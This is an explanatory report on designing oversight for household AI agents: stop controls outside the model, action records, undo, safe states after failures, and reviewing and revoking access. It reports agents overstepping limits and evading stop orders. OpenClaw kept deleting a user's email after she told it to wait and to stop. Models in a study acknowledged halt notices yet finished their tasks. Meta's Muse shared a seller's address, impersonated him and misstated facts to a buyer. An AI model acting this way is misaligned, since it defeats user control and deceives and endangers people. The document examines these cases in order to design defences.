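Household devices can fail even when their rules are correct, because the power or network is down. In July 2018, He, Martinez and colleagues surveyed 72 owners of smart devices about their bad experiences in *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*. A network failure or power cut had frustrated 25 of them, and nine mentioned being unable to work out why a device had lost its connection.

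Some people suspected an intruder or a hacker. One participant's sister-in-law was away when her outdoor cameras went dark, and she thought somebody had tampered with them. The participant drove over and found that the whole area had lost power. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An owner in a place with frequent outages may dismiss a real break-in as another outage.

The survey asked directly about outages, and most participants were under 35 and owned only one or two types of device, so it can't show how common these problems are. But He and colleagues propose a sensible remedy. A manufacturer's servers can detect whether one home or a whole district has gone offline and notify the owner. For Ana, "all devices lost power at 14:10, and so did the neighboring streets" would be much more useful than "camera offline".

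A language model could also watch for trouble, but it may raise too many false alarms. Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SmartBench*, tested 13 models on 4,400 records of homes, half of which contained a planted fault. Some records were snapshots, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Others were sequences of events, such as a tap that stayed on too long. These are the results for three of the models:

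| Model | Snapshots: faults caught | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: faults caught | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69 percent | 5.5 percent | 49 percent | 22 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 percent | 30 percent | 80 percent | 59 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 percent | 42 percent | 59 percent | 40 percent |

The false-alarm columns give the share of normal records that the model flagged. Even GPT-5's 5.5 percent would be too high a rate in a home, where faults are rare. If an agent checked a snapshot every hour and one of the month's 720 snapshots contained a fault, it would raise about 40 false alarms (719 × 0.055) and have almost a one-in-three chance of missing the fault.

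The models also struggled to identify the devices responsible. Zou and colleagues scored this from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the devices a model named and the correct ones. The best scores were 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better, but they would need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful as hourly monitors. Ordinary code can already check for known dangers, such as an unlocked door when everyone is out. A model is more useful for explaining an alarm or suggesting other things to check.

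### An agent that went on deleting email

The email-deleting agent that Yan mentions belonged to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who lost control of it in February 2026. It was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini and messaged from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it and a screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began clearing out the inbox anyway. At 18:00 she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

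Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, where it behaved well. She says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary so that the rest fits within the model's limit. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

That would explain why the agent started deleting but not why it continued after her later messages. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, certain phrases end a task when they are the whole message. By default, any other message sent during a task goes to the model as guidance at its next step. The OpenClaw version dated the day after Yue's posts added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a task, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Her commands therefore probably reached the model as ordinary text, if they reached it at all.

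Adding the phrases was a useful fix, but a frightened user could easily choose other words. The FAQ still tells people to ask the agent itself to end programs it left running in the background.

According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent afterwards admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do it again. That promise is unreliable, because the next compaction could remove it too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that run agents, recommends restoring rules from their original source after each compaction. But the model may ignore a restored rule too, so a rule against deleting without approval still needs fixed enforcement that doesn't depend on the model obeying it.

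### A stop control outside the conversation

A model can acknowledge an order to stop and still carry on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents check a server's health and sent a halt notice after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in the output of a command. In the 20 trials where it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the job anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80 percent of the time in the same set-up.

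Munirathinam also tested code that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt signal appeared. It worked in 120 of 120 trials across six models, while asking the models to stop on the same task worked 23 percent of the time. The code worked every time because it didn't rely on the model to follow an instruction, which is the reason to build a stop control this way. Several of the models are old, and newer ones may follow stop requests more often. Still, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that even capable web agents often continued on outdated assumptions after a user revised or withdrew a request.

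For Ana's agent, pressing stop should have these effects:

1. The program that runs the model blocks every new tool call and every new request to the model.
2. It cancels commands that are waiting or scheduled, and shuts down any background programs and other agents that the task started.
3. It reads the state of the devices and shows Ana what the agent finished, what it left half done and which automation rules it created, because those rules run without the agent.

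It's hard to get all of this right. In tests, Joshi's agent program started no new actions after it was stopped, but it still failed the wider checklist item on stopping.

Stopping instantly can also leave the home in a bad state. Suppose the agent turns off the alarm to let Jo in, and Ana presses stop before the agent turns it back on. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent take the smallest step needed to leave things safe, but this again relies on the model. A timer in the alarm itself would be better, because it would turn the alarm back on after ten minutes whatever happens to the agent.

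The stop button has to be somewhere Ana can reach. Yue's agent ran at home, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. If an agent runs on a company's servers, unplugging the router at home would cut it off from the lamps but not from Ana's inbox. A household therefore needs a button in the phone app and another at home, and each should confirm that the agent has stopped. Anyone in the house should be able to press it, since a needless stop usually causes only a delay.

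### What a useful record contains

To repair a mistake, Ana needs to know who asked for the action, what the agent did, why it was allowed to, and how to reverse it. An entry for the heating might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Ben, from his phone at 20:14: "it's cold in here" |
| What the agent did | Changed the living-room thermostat from 20 to 22 degrees |
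| Why it could | Within the range that Ana and Ben agreed |
| Result | Thermostat reported 22 degrees at 20:15 |
| How to reverse it | Set it back to 20, unless someone has changed it since |

The reason given for an agent's action should come from the program's own data, such as the request and the permission that applied. Any explanation from the model should be labeled as the model's.

The program should log each action before taking it and add the result afterward, as Joshi recommends for any action with outside effects. If the power fails in between, Ana can see that the agent tried to unlock the door and that the result is unknown. The record also needs to give one accurate reason why each task ended. Joshi warns that some programs record a task that ended in an error as "completed", so the failure doesn't show in the history.

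The same history should include changes that the agent didn't make. If the heating turns off, Ana should be able to tell whether the agent, a rule, a person or a power cut caused it. To protect privacy, entries about who came and went should expire sooner than the rest.

### What can be undone

An undo button can restore a setting, but it can't always reverse what happened in the meantime:

| Action | What Ana can restore | What she can't | How long she has |
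|---|---|---|---|
| Change the thermostat | The old temperature | Energy used and an uncomfortable evening | No deadline |
| Delete an email | The message, from the trash | A reply she failed to send in time | About 30 days in Gmail |
| Send a message | Nothing, once it has gone; she can only correct it | What the recipient has read | Seconds, if the service delays sending |
| Unlock the front door | The lock | Whatever happened while the door was unlocked | Until someone comes in |

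Software can make some of these actions easier to reverse, though not unlocking a door. The agent could have permission to move mail to the trash but not to empty it, and its program could hold non-urgent messages for ten minutes before sending them.

A speed limit reduces the damage when an agent repeats a mistake. If an agent deletes *r* emails a minute and the user takes *t* minutes to notice and stop it, they lose *rt* emails. At 100 emails a minute, a five-minute delay means 500 lost emails. A limit of ten a minute would reduce the loss to 50, and the agent could still clear a large inbox overnight.

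Undoing also gets harder when a task has several steps. When the agent moved the cleaning to Thursday, it changed the calendar, the heating and Jo's door code, then wrote to Jo. If Ana reverses only the first three, Jo will arrive on Thursday and find that her code doesn't work. The agent should therefore send the message only after the other steps have succeeded, and offer to send Jo a correction if Ana undoes the task.

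The program also has to check for later changes before it undoes anything. If the agent raised the heating from 20 to 22 and Ana has since lowered it to 19, undoing the agent's change would set it back to 20 and overrule her. Ordinary code can prevent this by comparing the current setting with the one the agent left and, if they differ, asking the user before changing it.

### Safe states after a failure

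A safe state is the condition a device should be in when the power, the network or the agent fails. Returning to a device's last setting isn't always safe. He and colleagues give the example of a power outage from 19:00 to 1:00. A lamp that was on before the outage could wake people if it came back on, while an air conditioner probably should resume. They suggest letting people choose a recovery state for each device, or inferring it from the household's rules. If a rule turns the lights off at 22:00, they should stay off when the power returns at 1:00.

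One participant in their survey had to reprogram a thermostat after a 45-minute power cut, so devices also need to keep their settings when the power fails. Ordinary code is better than a language model for handling recovery, since language models did badly on simulated power cuts in tests by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez.

Possible safe states for Ana's home are:

| | When the power returns | When the network or the model fails |
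|---|---|---|
| Lamps | Off at night, otherwise as before | Wall switches still work |
| Heating | Follows the schedule for the current time | The thermostat keeps its own schedule |
| Front door | Keeps its position, and always opens from inside | The keypad still accepts valid codes |
| The agent's unfinished tasks | Wait for Ana's approval | Stop, and outdated commands expire |

Commands need to expire because a network may deliver them late. If the agent sends a command to unlock the door for Jo at 9:00 and the connection fails until 14:00, the door must not unlock when the connection returns. A home hub that works without the internet could keep ordinary rules running during the outage.

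People disagree most about locks. Some electric locks open when they lose power ("fail-safe") so that people can escape a fire. Others stay locked ("fail-secure") so that a burglar can't get in by cutting the power. A rule that unlocks the doors when the smoke alarm sounds raises the same conflict. It could help firefighters and people who can't manage the lock, but a false alarm would leave the house unlocked.

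The inside knob settles much of the dispute, because it lets people out without electricity, a code or a key. Many battery-powered home locks already work this way and stay locked or unlocked when the battery dies. But a small child or a disabled person may not be able to turn the knob, and a dead battery can still lock someone out. The household may need a suitable handle, a neighbor with a spare key, or an alarm that calls for help. The agent shouldn't have to decide during an emergency whether to guard against fire or burglary.

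### The requirement for monitoring, stopping and undoing

The program that runs the agent should record each action before it happens, including who requested it, which permission allowed it and how to reverse it, then add the result afterward. A stop control should work without relying on the model, cancel waiting commands and show what is unfinished. The agent should prefer actions that people can undo, carry out irreversible steps last and limit how fast it repeats them. Every device should have a safe state that doesn't depend on the agent, and people must always be able to get out of the home.

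The case for a stop control outside the model is strong because a controlled comparison and a real incident support it, and the mechanism is simple. Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that people need help repairing automations and moderate evidence that marking past mistakes helps. The proposals for records, undo and safe states make sense, but nobody has tested them together in homes with personal agents.

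Ana puts a stop button on her phone and another on the kitchen wall, and tries both while the agent is doing something harmless. The agent can move email to the trash but can't empty it. An ordinary program warns the family if the front door is unlocked for more than five minutes at night. Ana and Ben switch off the router one afternoon to check that the lights, the heating and the door still work.

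## Reviewing access and taking it back

Pressing stop ends a task but leaves the agent's access in place. The next morning, Ana's agent can still open her inbox, the calendar for a school trip that ended in March, and her account at a furniture shop she used once. This gradual growth in what an agent can reach is called permission creep. It can happen even if every grant was sensible when Ana approved it, so careful limits at the start don't prevent it.

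### How access grows

New grants pile up because each new errand may need another app, and every request seems reasonable by itself.

Agents also keep access after they no longer need it. Ana connected the trip calendar so the agent could remind Mia to pack, and nothing disconnected it when Mia came home.

An old permission can also come to cover more than Ana intended, even though no one has changed a setting and her list of permissions looks the same. If she lets the agent control every device in the home, that permission will include the lock she buys next year. If she starts putting medical appointments in a calendar the agent can read, it can read those too.

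### Connected apps that people had forgotten

Google accounts have had this problem for years, because people connect outside apps to their mail, calendars and files. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 432 people what they remembered connecting. Then 214 of them installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps with access to their accounts.

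Of these 214 people, 143 had at least one connected app, not counting services where they only used Google to sign in. They had a mean of six apps and a median of three, and one person had 49. The apps had had access for 285 days on average, and one for almost seven years.

The extension then showed each person up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one picked at random.

| Among the 143 people with connected apps | Share |
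|---|---|
| Could not remember authorizing at least one app they saw | 33 percent |
| Had not known that at least one could reach their Google data | 49 percent |
| Thought at least one permission was unnecessary | 61 percent |
| Rarely or never reviewed their connected apps | 80 percent |
| Wanted to remove at least one app they saw | 43 percent |

Nobody answered for more than three apps, so people with long lists had probably forgotten more than these figures show. People also underestimated what they had connected. In the first survey, 95 of the people who later returned said they had never given an outside app access or weren't sure, but 52 of them had given at least one app access.

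Most people rarely or never open the page with this list, but within a few minutes of seeing it, about half of the 214 participants said they would change a setting, and over 70 percent planned to look again in six months. These were intentions, and Balash and colleagues warn that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

An app's age was a poor sign that people no longer wanted it. They wanted to keep 76 percent of their oldest apps but only 56 percent of their newest, and they had used the oldest ones more recently. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support a rule that revokes the oldest apps' access first. Recent use was a better guide. The odds that someone wanted to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if they had used it in the past month.

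Some participants were surprised that an app they had deleted from their phone could still access their account. Ana could make the same mistake with an agent that runs on a company's servers, because deleting its app from her phone might not end the agent's access.

The participants were mostly under 35. The most common permission covered activity in Google's games, so a lot of the forgotten access was fairly harmless. A personal agent's access is less harmless, and it is also harder to count because Google's page might list the agent once, while the agent's own settings list the bank, the shops and the thermostat.

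### Permissions that end by themselves

If most people don't review access, software can remove some of it for them. Android 11 began doing this in 2020 by resetting the permissions of apps that nobody had opened for a few months. Previously, an app could ask once for a sensitive permission and keep it until the user revoked it, removed the app or cleared its data, according to XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices*. Google (2021) explained that people with dozens of apps struggle to keep track of the permissions they have granted, and announced that it would extend the feature to billions of older devices.

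The reset covers permissions such as location, camera, contacts and microphone. 9to5Google notes that it doesn't interfere with everyday use, because it only affects apps that have gone unused for at least three months. Someone who returns to an app after a reset has to grant its permissions again.

Google turned auto-permission reset on by default, so it also protects people who never open their settings. Users can exempt an app, and PhoneArena's *Google releases the auto-permission reset feature to older phones* notes that developers can have their apps request an exemption. An agent's maker would have the same incentive, and a household should be suspicious if the agent requests an exemption for everything.

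Apple tried scheduled renewals instead. In 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia prompted people every week to confirm that their screen-recording apps should keep their access. After complaints, Apple made the prompts monthly, according to *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024). MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reports that Apple soon reduced the prompts again for people who used such apps daily.

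Android's reset affects people who have stopped using an app and may never notice, while Apple's prompts kept interrupting people who plainly still wanted their apps. Even so, billauer.co.il's *Android 12* reports a way to exempt single apps from the reset but none to turn it off altogether, and complains about losing that choice.

Android's rule needs one change to suit an agent. A phone app counts as used when a person opens it, but an agent can use its access when nobody has asked it to. If Ana's agent looks through the trip calendar every morning while preparing suggestions, the calendar never counts as unused. The period of disuse should be counted from the last time the agent needed the access for something Ana asked for, including a standing task she set up.

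### One new connection a week

Suppose Ana approves one new connection a week and never removes any. After a year, 52 are live. If each one expires after 30 days and she renews none, only those from the last 30 days remain, which is 30 ÷ 7, or about four. In general, if she approves *r* connections a day and each lasts *L* days, the number settles at

*r* × *L*

and stops growing, however many years she keeps the agent. Without expiry it grows for as long as she keeps approving requests.

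But Ana will want to keep some of the 52 connections. Suppose ten serve errands that come up every few days, and the other 42 were each for a single task. When a connection expires, the agent waits until a task needs it before asking her to approve it again.

| Rule | Live after a year | Renewal prompts in the next year, for the ten she uses |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 52 | None |
| Expires a year after approval | 52 | 10 |
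| Expires 30 days after approval | About 14 | About 120 |
| Expires after 30 days without a request that needs it | About 14 | None |

The 14 are the ten Ana uses and the three or four most recent of the others. Expiry by date and expiry by disuse leave her with about the same access, but with expiry by date she gets a prompt every three days. Those prompts would add to prompt fatigue, because she would approve nearly all of them.

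Many of the single-task connections shouldn't last even 30 days. If Ana gives the agent access to the furniture shop's site to check a delivery date, the permission can end when the agent reports the date. This adds no permission prompts unless she needs the agent to use the site again.

Survey answers favor occasional reviews over constant renewal. When Balash and colleagues asked people how often Google should require them to reapprove their apps, 59 percent chose once a year and 29 percent once a month. However, 53 percent also agreed that apps should seek approval every time they access the account. None of them had experienced this, and with an agent it could mean dozens of prompts a day.

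Expiry by disuse can also remove a permission that Ana still needs. Permission to shut off the water after a leak might go unused for two years and then matter a great deal. The agent should warn Ana before such a permission lapses, and she should be able to exempt it. Fixed expiry dates still make sense for a few dangerous permissions, such as unlocking the front door, because she would get few renewal prompts and whether to renew is less obvious.

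The renewal prompt for Ben's inbox should go to his own phone, not Ana's. If he no longer wants the connection, he can let it expire by ignoring the prompt, which is less conspicuous than disconnecting the inbox.

### How Muse gave out a seller's address

An expiry date does not fix a grant of access that is too broad from the start. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, according to AP, a buyer he had never heard from was outside his home.

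Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, gives the buyer's side. The buyer, Usman, thought he was talking to the seller, Robb, but Muse wrote all the replies. When Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, Muse immediately said yes. They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him an address. Hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was there, and got the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse sent an apology for having been "tied up".

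At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority it already had (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). According to AP, Robb later learned that Muse had shared his address because he granted it "always allow" permissions when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile. He had entered the address there as the pickup location, but he expected the agent to check with him before sharing it or accepting an offer.

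In Muse's defense, a buyer needs the pickup address eventually, and Robb had typed it in and chosen "always allow". But that label describes only how often the agent will ask, not which actions the setting covers. Here it covered answering questions, agreeing to a price, giving out a home address and inviting a stranger there. Robb could reasonably have wanted the agent to answer questions without approval but ask before doing anything else.

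No review schedule would have caught this in time. Separate permissions for each kind of action would have helped, and so would a prompt the first time the agent used an old permission for something with new consequences. Robb could have answered "Muse is about to give your home address to a buyer. Allow this?" with one tap. Neither measure would have prevented all of Muse's mistakes, though. On another item, it suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, an error Meta acknowledged. It also told Usman that Robb was home when he wasn't.

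Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he told AP that he might turn it back on. His case shows that a person who tests technology for a living can misunderstand "always allow", but a single incident can't show how often it misleads people.

### A disputed report and Apple's new controls

It isn't always clear what access a user has granted. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his giving it that access. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in" and that a user has to turn on both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that lets an app bypass most of the system's privacy protections. Aten said he had granted neither, AP reports. A record of which permission Muse used each time it read his notifications could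 have settled the dispute.

On October 2, 2026, soon after Aten's report, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It named no agent or company, but argued that the risks of such broad access will grow as agents become more capable. The permission can expose files, emails, messages and browsing history, so it can also expose the people a user writes to. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple had not yet given a date or any details.

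Apple said Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called this nonsense, because only a handful of the apps with the permission on his own Mac made backups. The others included app launchers, a news reader and a football game. He agreed that agents pose a risk, but worried that Apple would cripple useful software. His list also illustrates permission creep on one computer, since a football game has no obvious need to read his mail.

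The controls, described in Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), appeared in November in a test version of that release. When someone adds an app, the default button now lets them choose particular folders. To give the app access to everything, they have to pick "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter their password. A warning sign then stays next to the app's name in the settings.

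Letting users choose folders brings the Mac closer to least privilege. However, Tsai points out that an app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones it has been given, so it has to explain to the user what to click. Some people will probably grant access to everything because it is easier than working out the right folders.

The new controls also don't affect permissions users had already given, which Apple told developers would remain in effect. This avoids breaking backups and other software overnight, but an agent that got Full Disk Access in September keeps it, with none of the new confirmations. Apple could have given existing apps a few months and then asked users about each one again, though users would have had to answer one round of prompts.

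### What revoking leaves behind

Revoking an agent's access stops it from reading more data but doesn't undo what it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told AP that an agent with access to a credit card takes in all the past transactions within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" data it has already seen. If Ana connects her bank on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday, the agent may already have years of her spending records.

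After a user revokes an agent's access, information the agent collected may remain in its saved memories and conversation history. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation doesn't delete memories saved from it, so removing a fact completely means deleting both. Other services the agent passed the information to may also keep copies. Google tells its users that how long an outside app stores their data depends on that app's policy.

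AP summarized the terms for dots and Muse in October 2026. People can turn off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received. They can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, though their rights depend on where they live. Muse lets people delete their message history and other information. Under either company's terms, people who want their information deleted after disconnecting an account have to delete it themselves or request its deletion.

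Copies of data that a company keeps can also cause trouble later. In November, Montana was leading an investigation by several US states into reports that Muse had profiled users and shown some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). These reports are unproven. If a company mixed up its users' data this way, someone who had disconnected their bank a week earlier could still be affected.

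What Ana can recover depends on whether she can change the information:

| What the agent learned | What she can do | What she can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| The front-door code | Set a new one | Nothing that matters, once the old code stops working |
| Her card number | Ask the bank for a new card | Knowledge of past purchases |
| Her medical appointments | Delete memories and conversations, and request deletion | Anything the agent has already passed on |
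| Her home address | The same | What a buyer like Usman now knows |

It makes sense for a user to be most careful at the start with information she can't take back. If she shares her door code by mistake, she can change it in five minutes, but she can't undo a stranger learning her address.

Revoking one connection may also leave others open. If Ana disconnects the calendar but not her inbox, the agent can still read the invitations that arrive there. A thorough removal would go in this order:

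1. Ana stops the agent, so that it doesn't start anything new while she works.
2. She removes its access on the service's own site as well as in the agent's settings. The service can then refuse the old token even if the agent's program still has a copy.
3. She signs the agent out of any websites it entered through a browser, and changes passwords and door codes it has seen.
4. She deletes the automation rules it created and cancels any payment authorization that hasn't expired, because these can work without the connection.
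5. She deletes its memories and the related conversations, and asks the company to delete the rest.
6. She asks the agent to read something from the disconnected account. It should fail.

The last step matters because removing a permission doesn't always end access, as Michael and Roesner found when an old Claude Cowork session kept its access to a folder. The agent could answer from memory, so Ana should ask about something new, such as a calendar entry she added a minute earlier.

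Few people will go through six steps for every app. A product could handle most of these steps with one button that disconnects the account, lists the rules and codes that depend on it, and offers to delete what the agent learned there. Deletion should remain a separate choice because the agent's log may be Ana's only evidence in a dispute over a purchase, or Ben's only proof that someone searched his inbox.

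### The requirement for reviewing and revoking access

Access for a single task should end with the task. Other access should expire after a period in which no request has needed it, with a warning before a safety-related permission lapses. The agent's program should ask again when an old permission would cover a new device, a new kind of data or an action with new consequences. One page should list everything the agent can reach, who approved it and when a request last needed it. Revoking access should take effect at once, and the product should then show what information remains and offer to delete it.

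Balash and colleagues looked at real accounts, so there is good evidence that people forget what they have connected and seldom check. Android's reset shows that automatic expiry can work on billions of devices, but nobody has tested it on agents that use their access unprompted, and the 30-day period is a guess. The Muse incident supports asking for consent again when a permission takes on new consequences, though it is only one case. Deletion has the weakest support, because a household has to trust the company to carry it out.

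Ana sets every connection except the water shut-off to expire if no request has needed it for 30 days. Ben's inbox stays connected only while he keeps renewing it from his own phone. Twice a year, they go through the list of connections together and remove any that neither of them can explain. At the first review, they find the trip calendar, disconnect it, and delete the hotel address and the other parents' phone numbers that the agent had saved from it.
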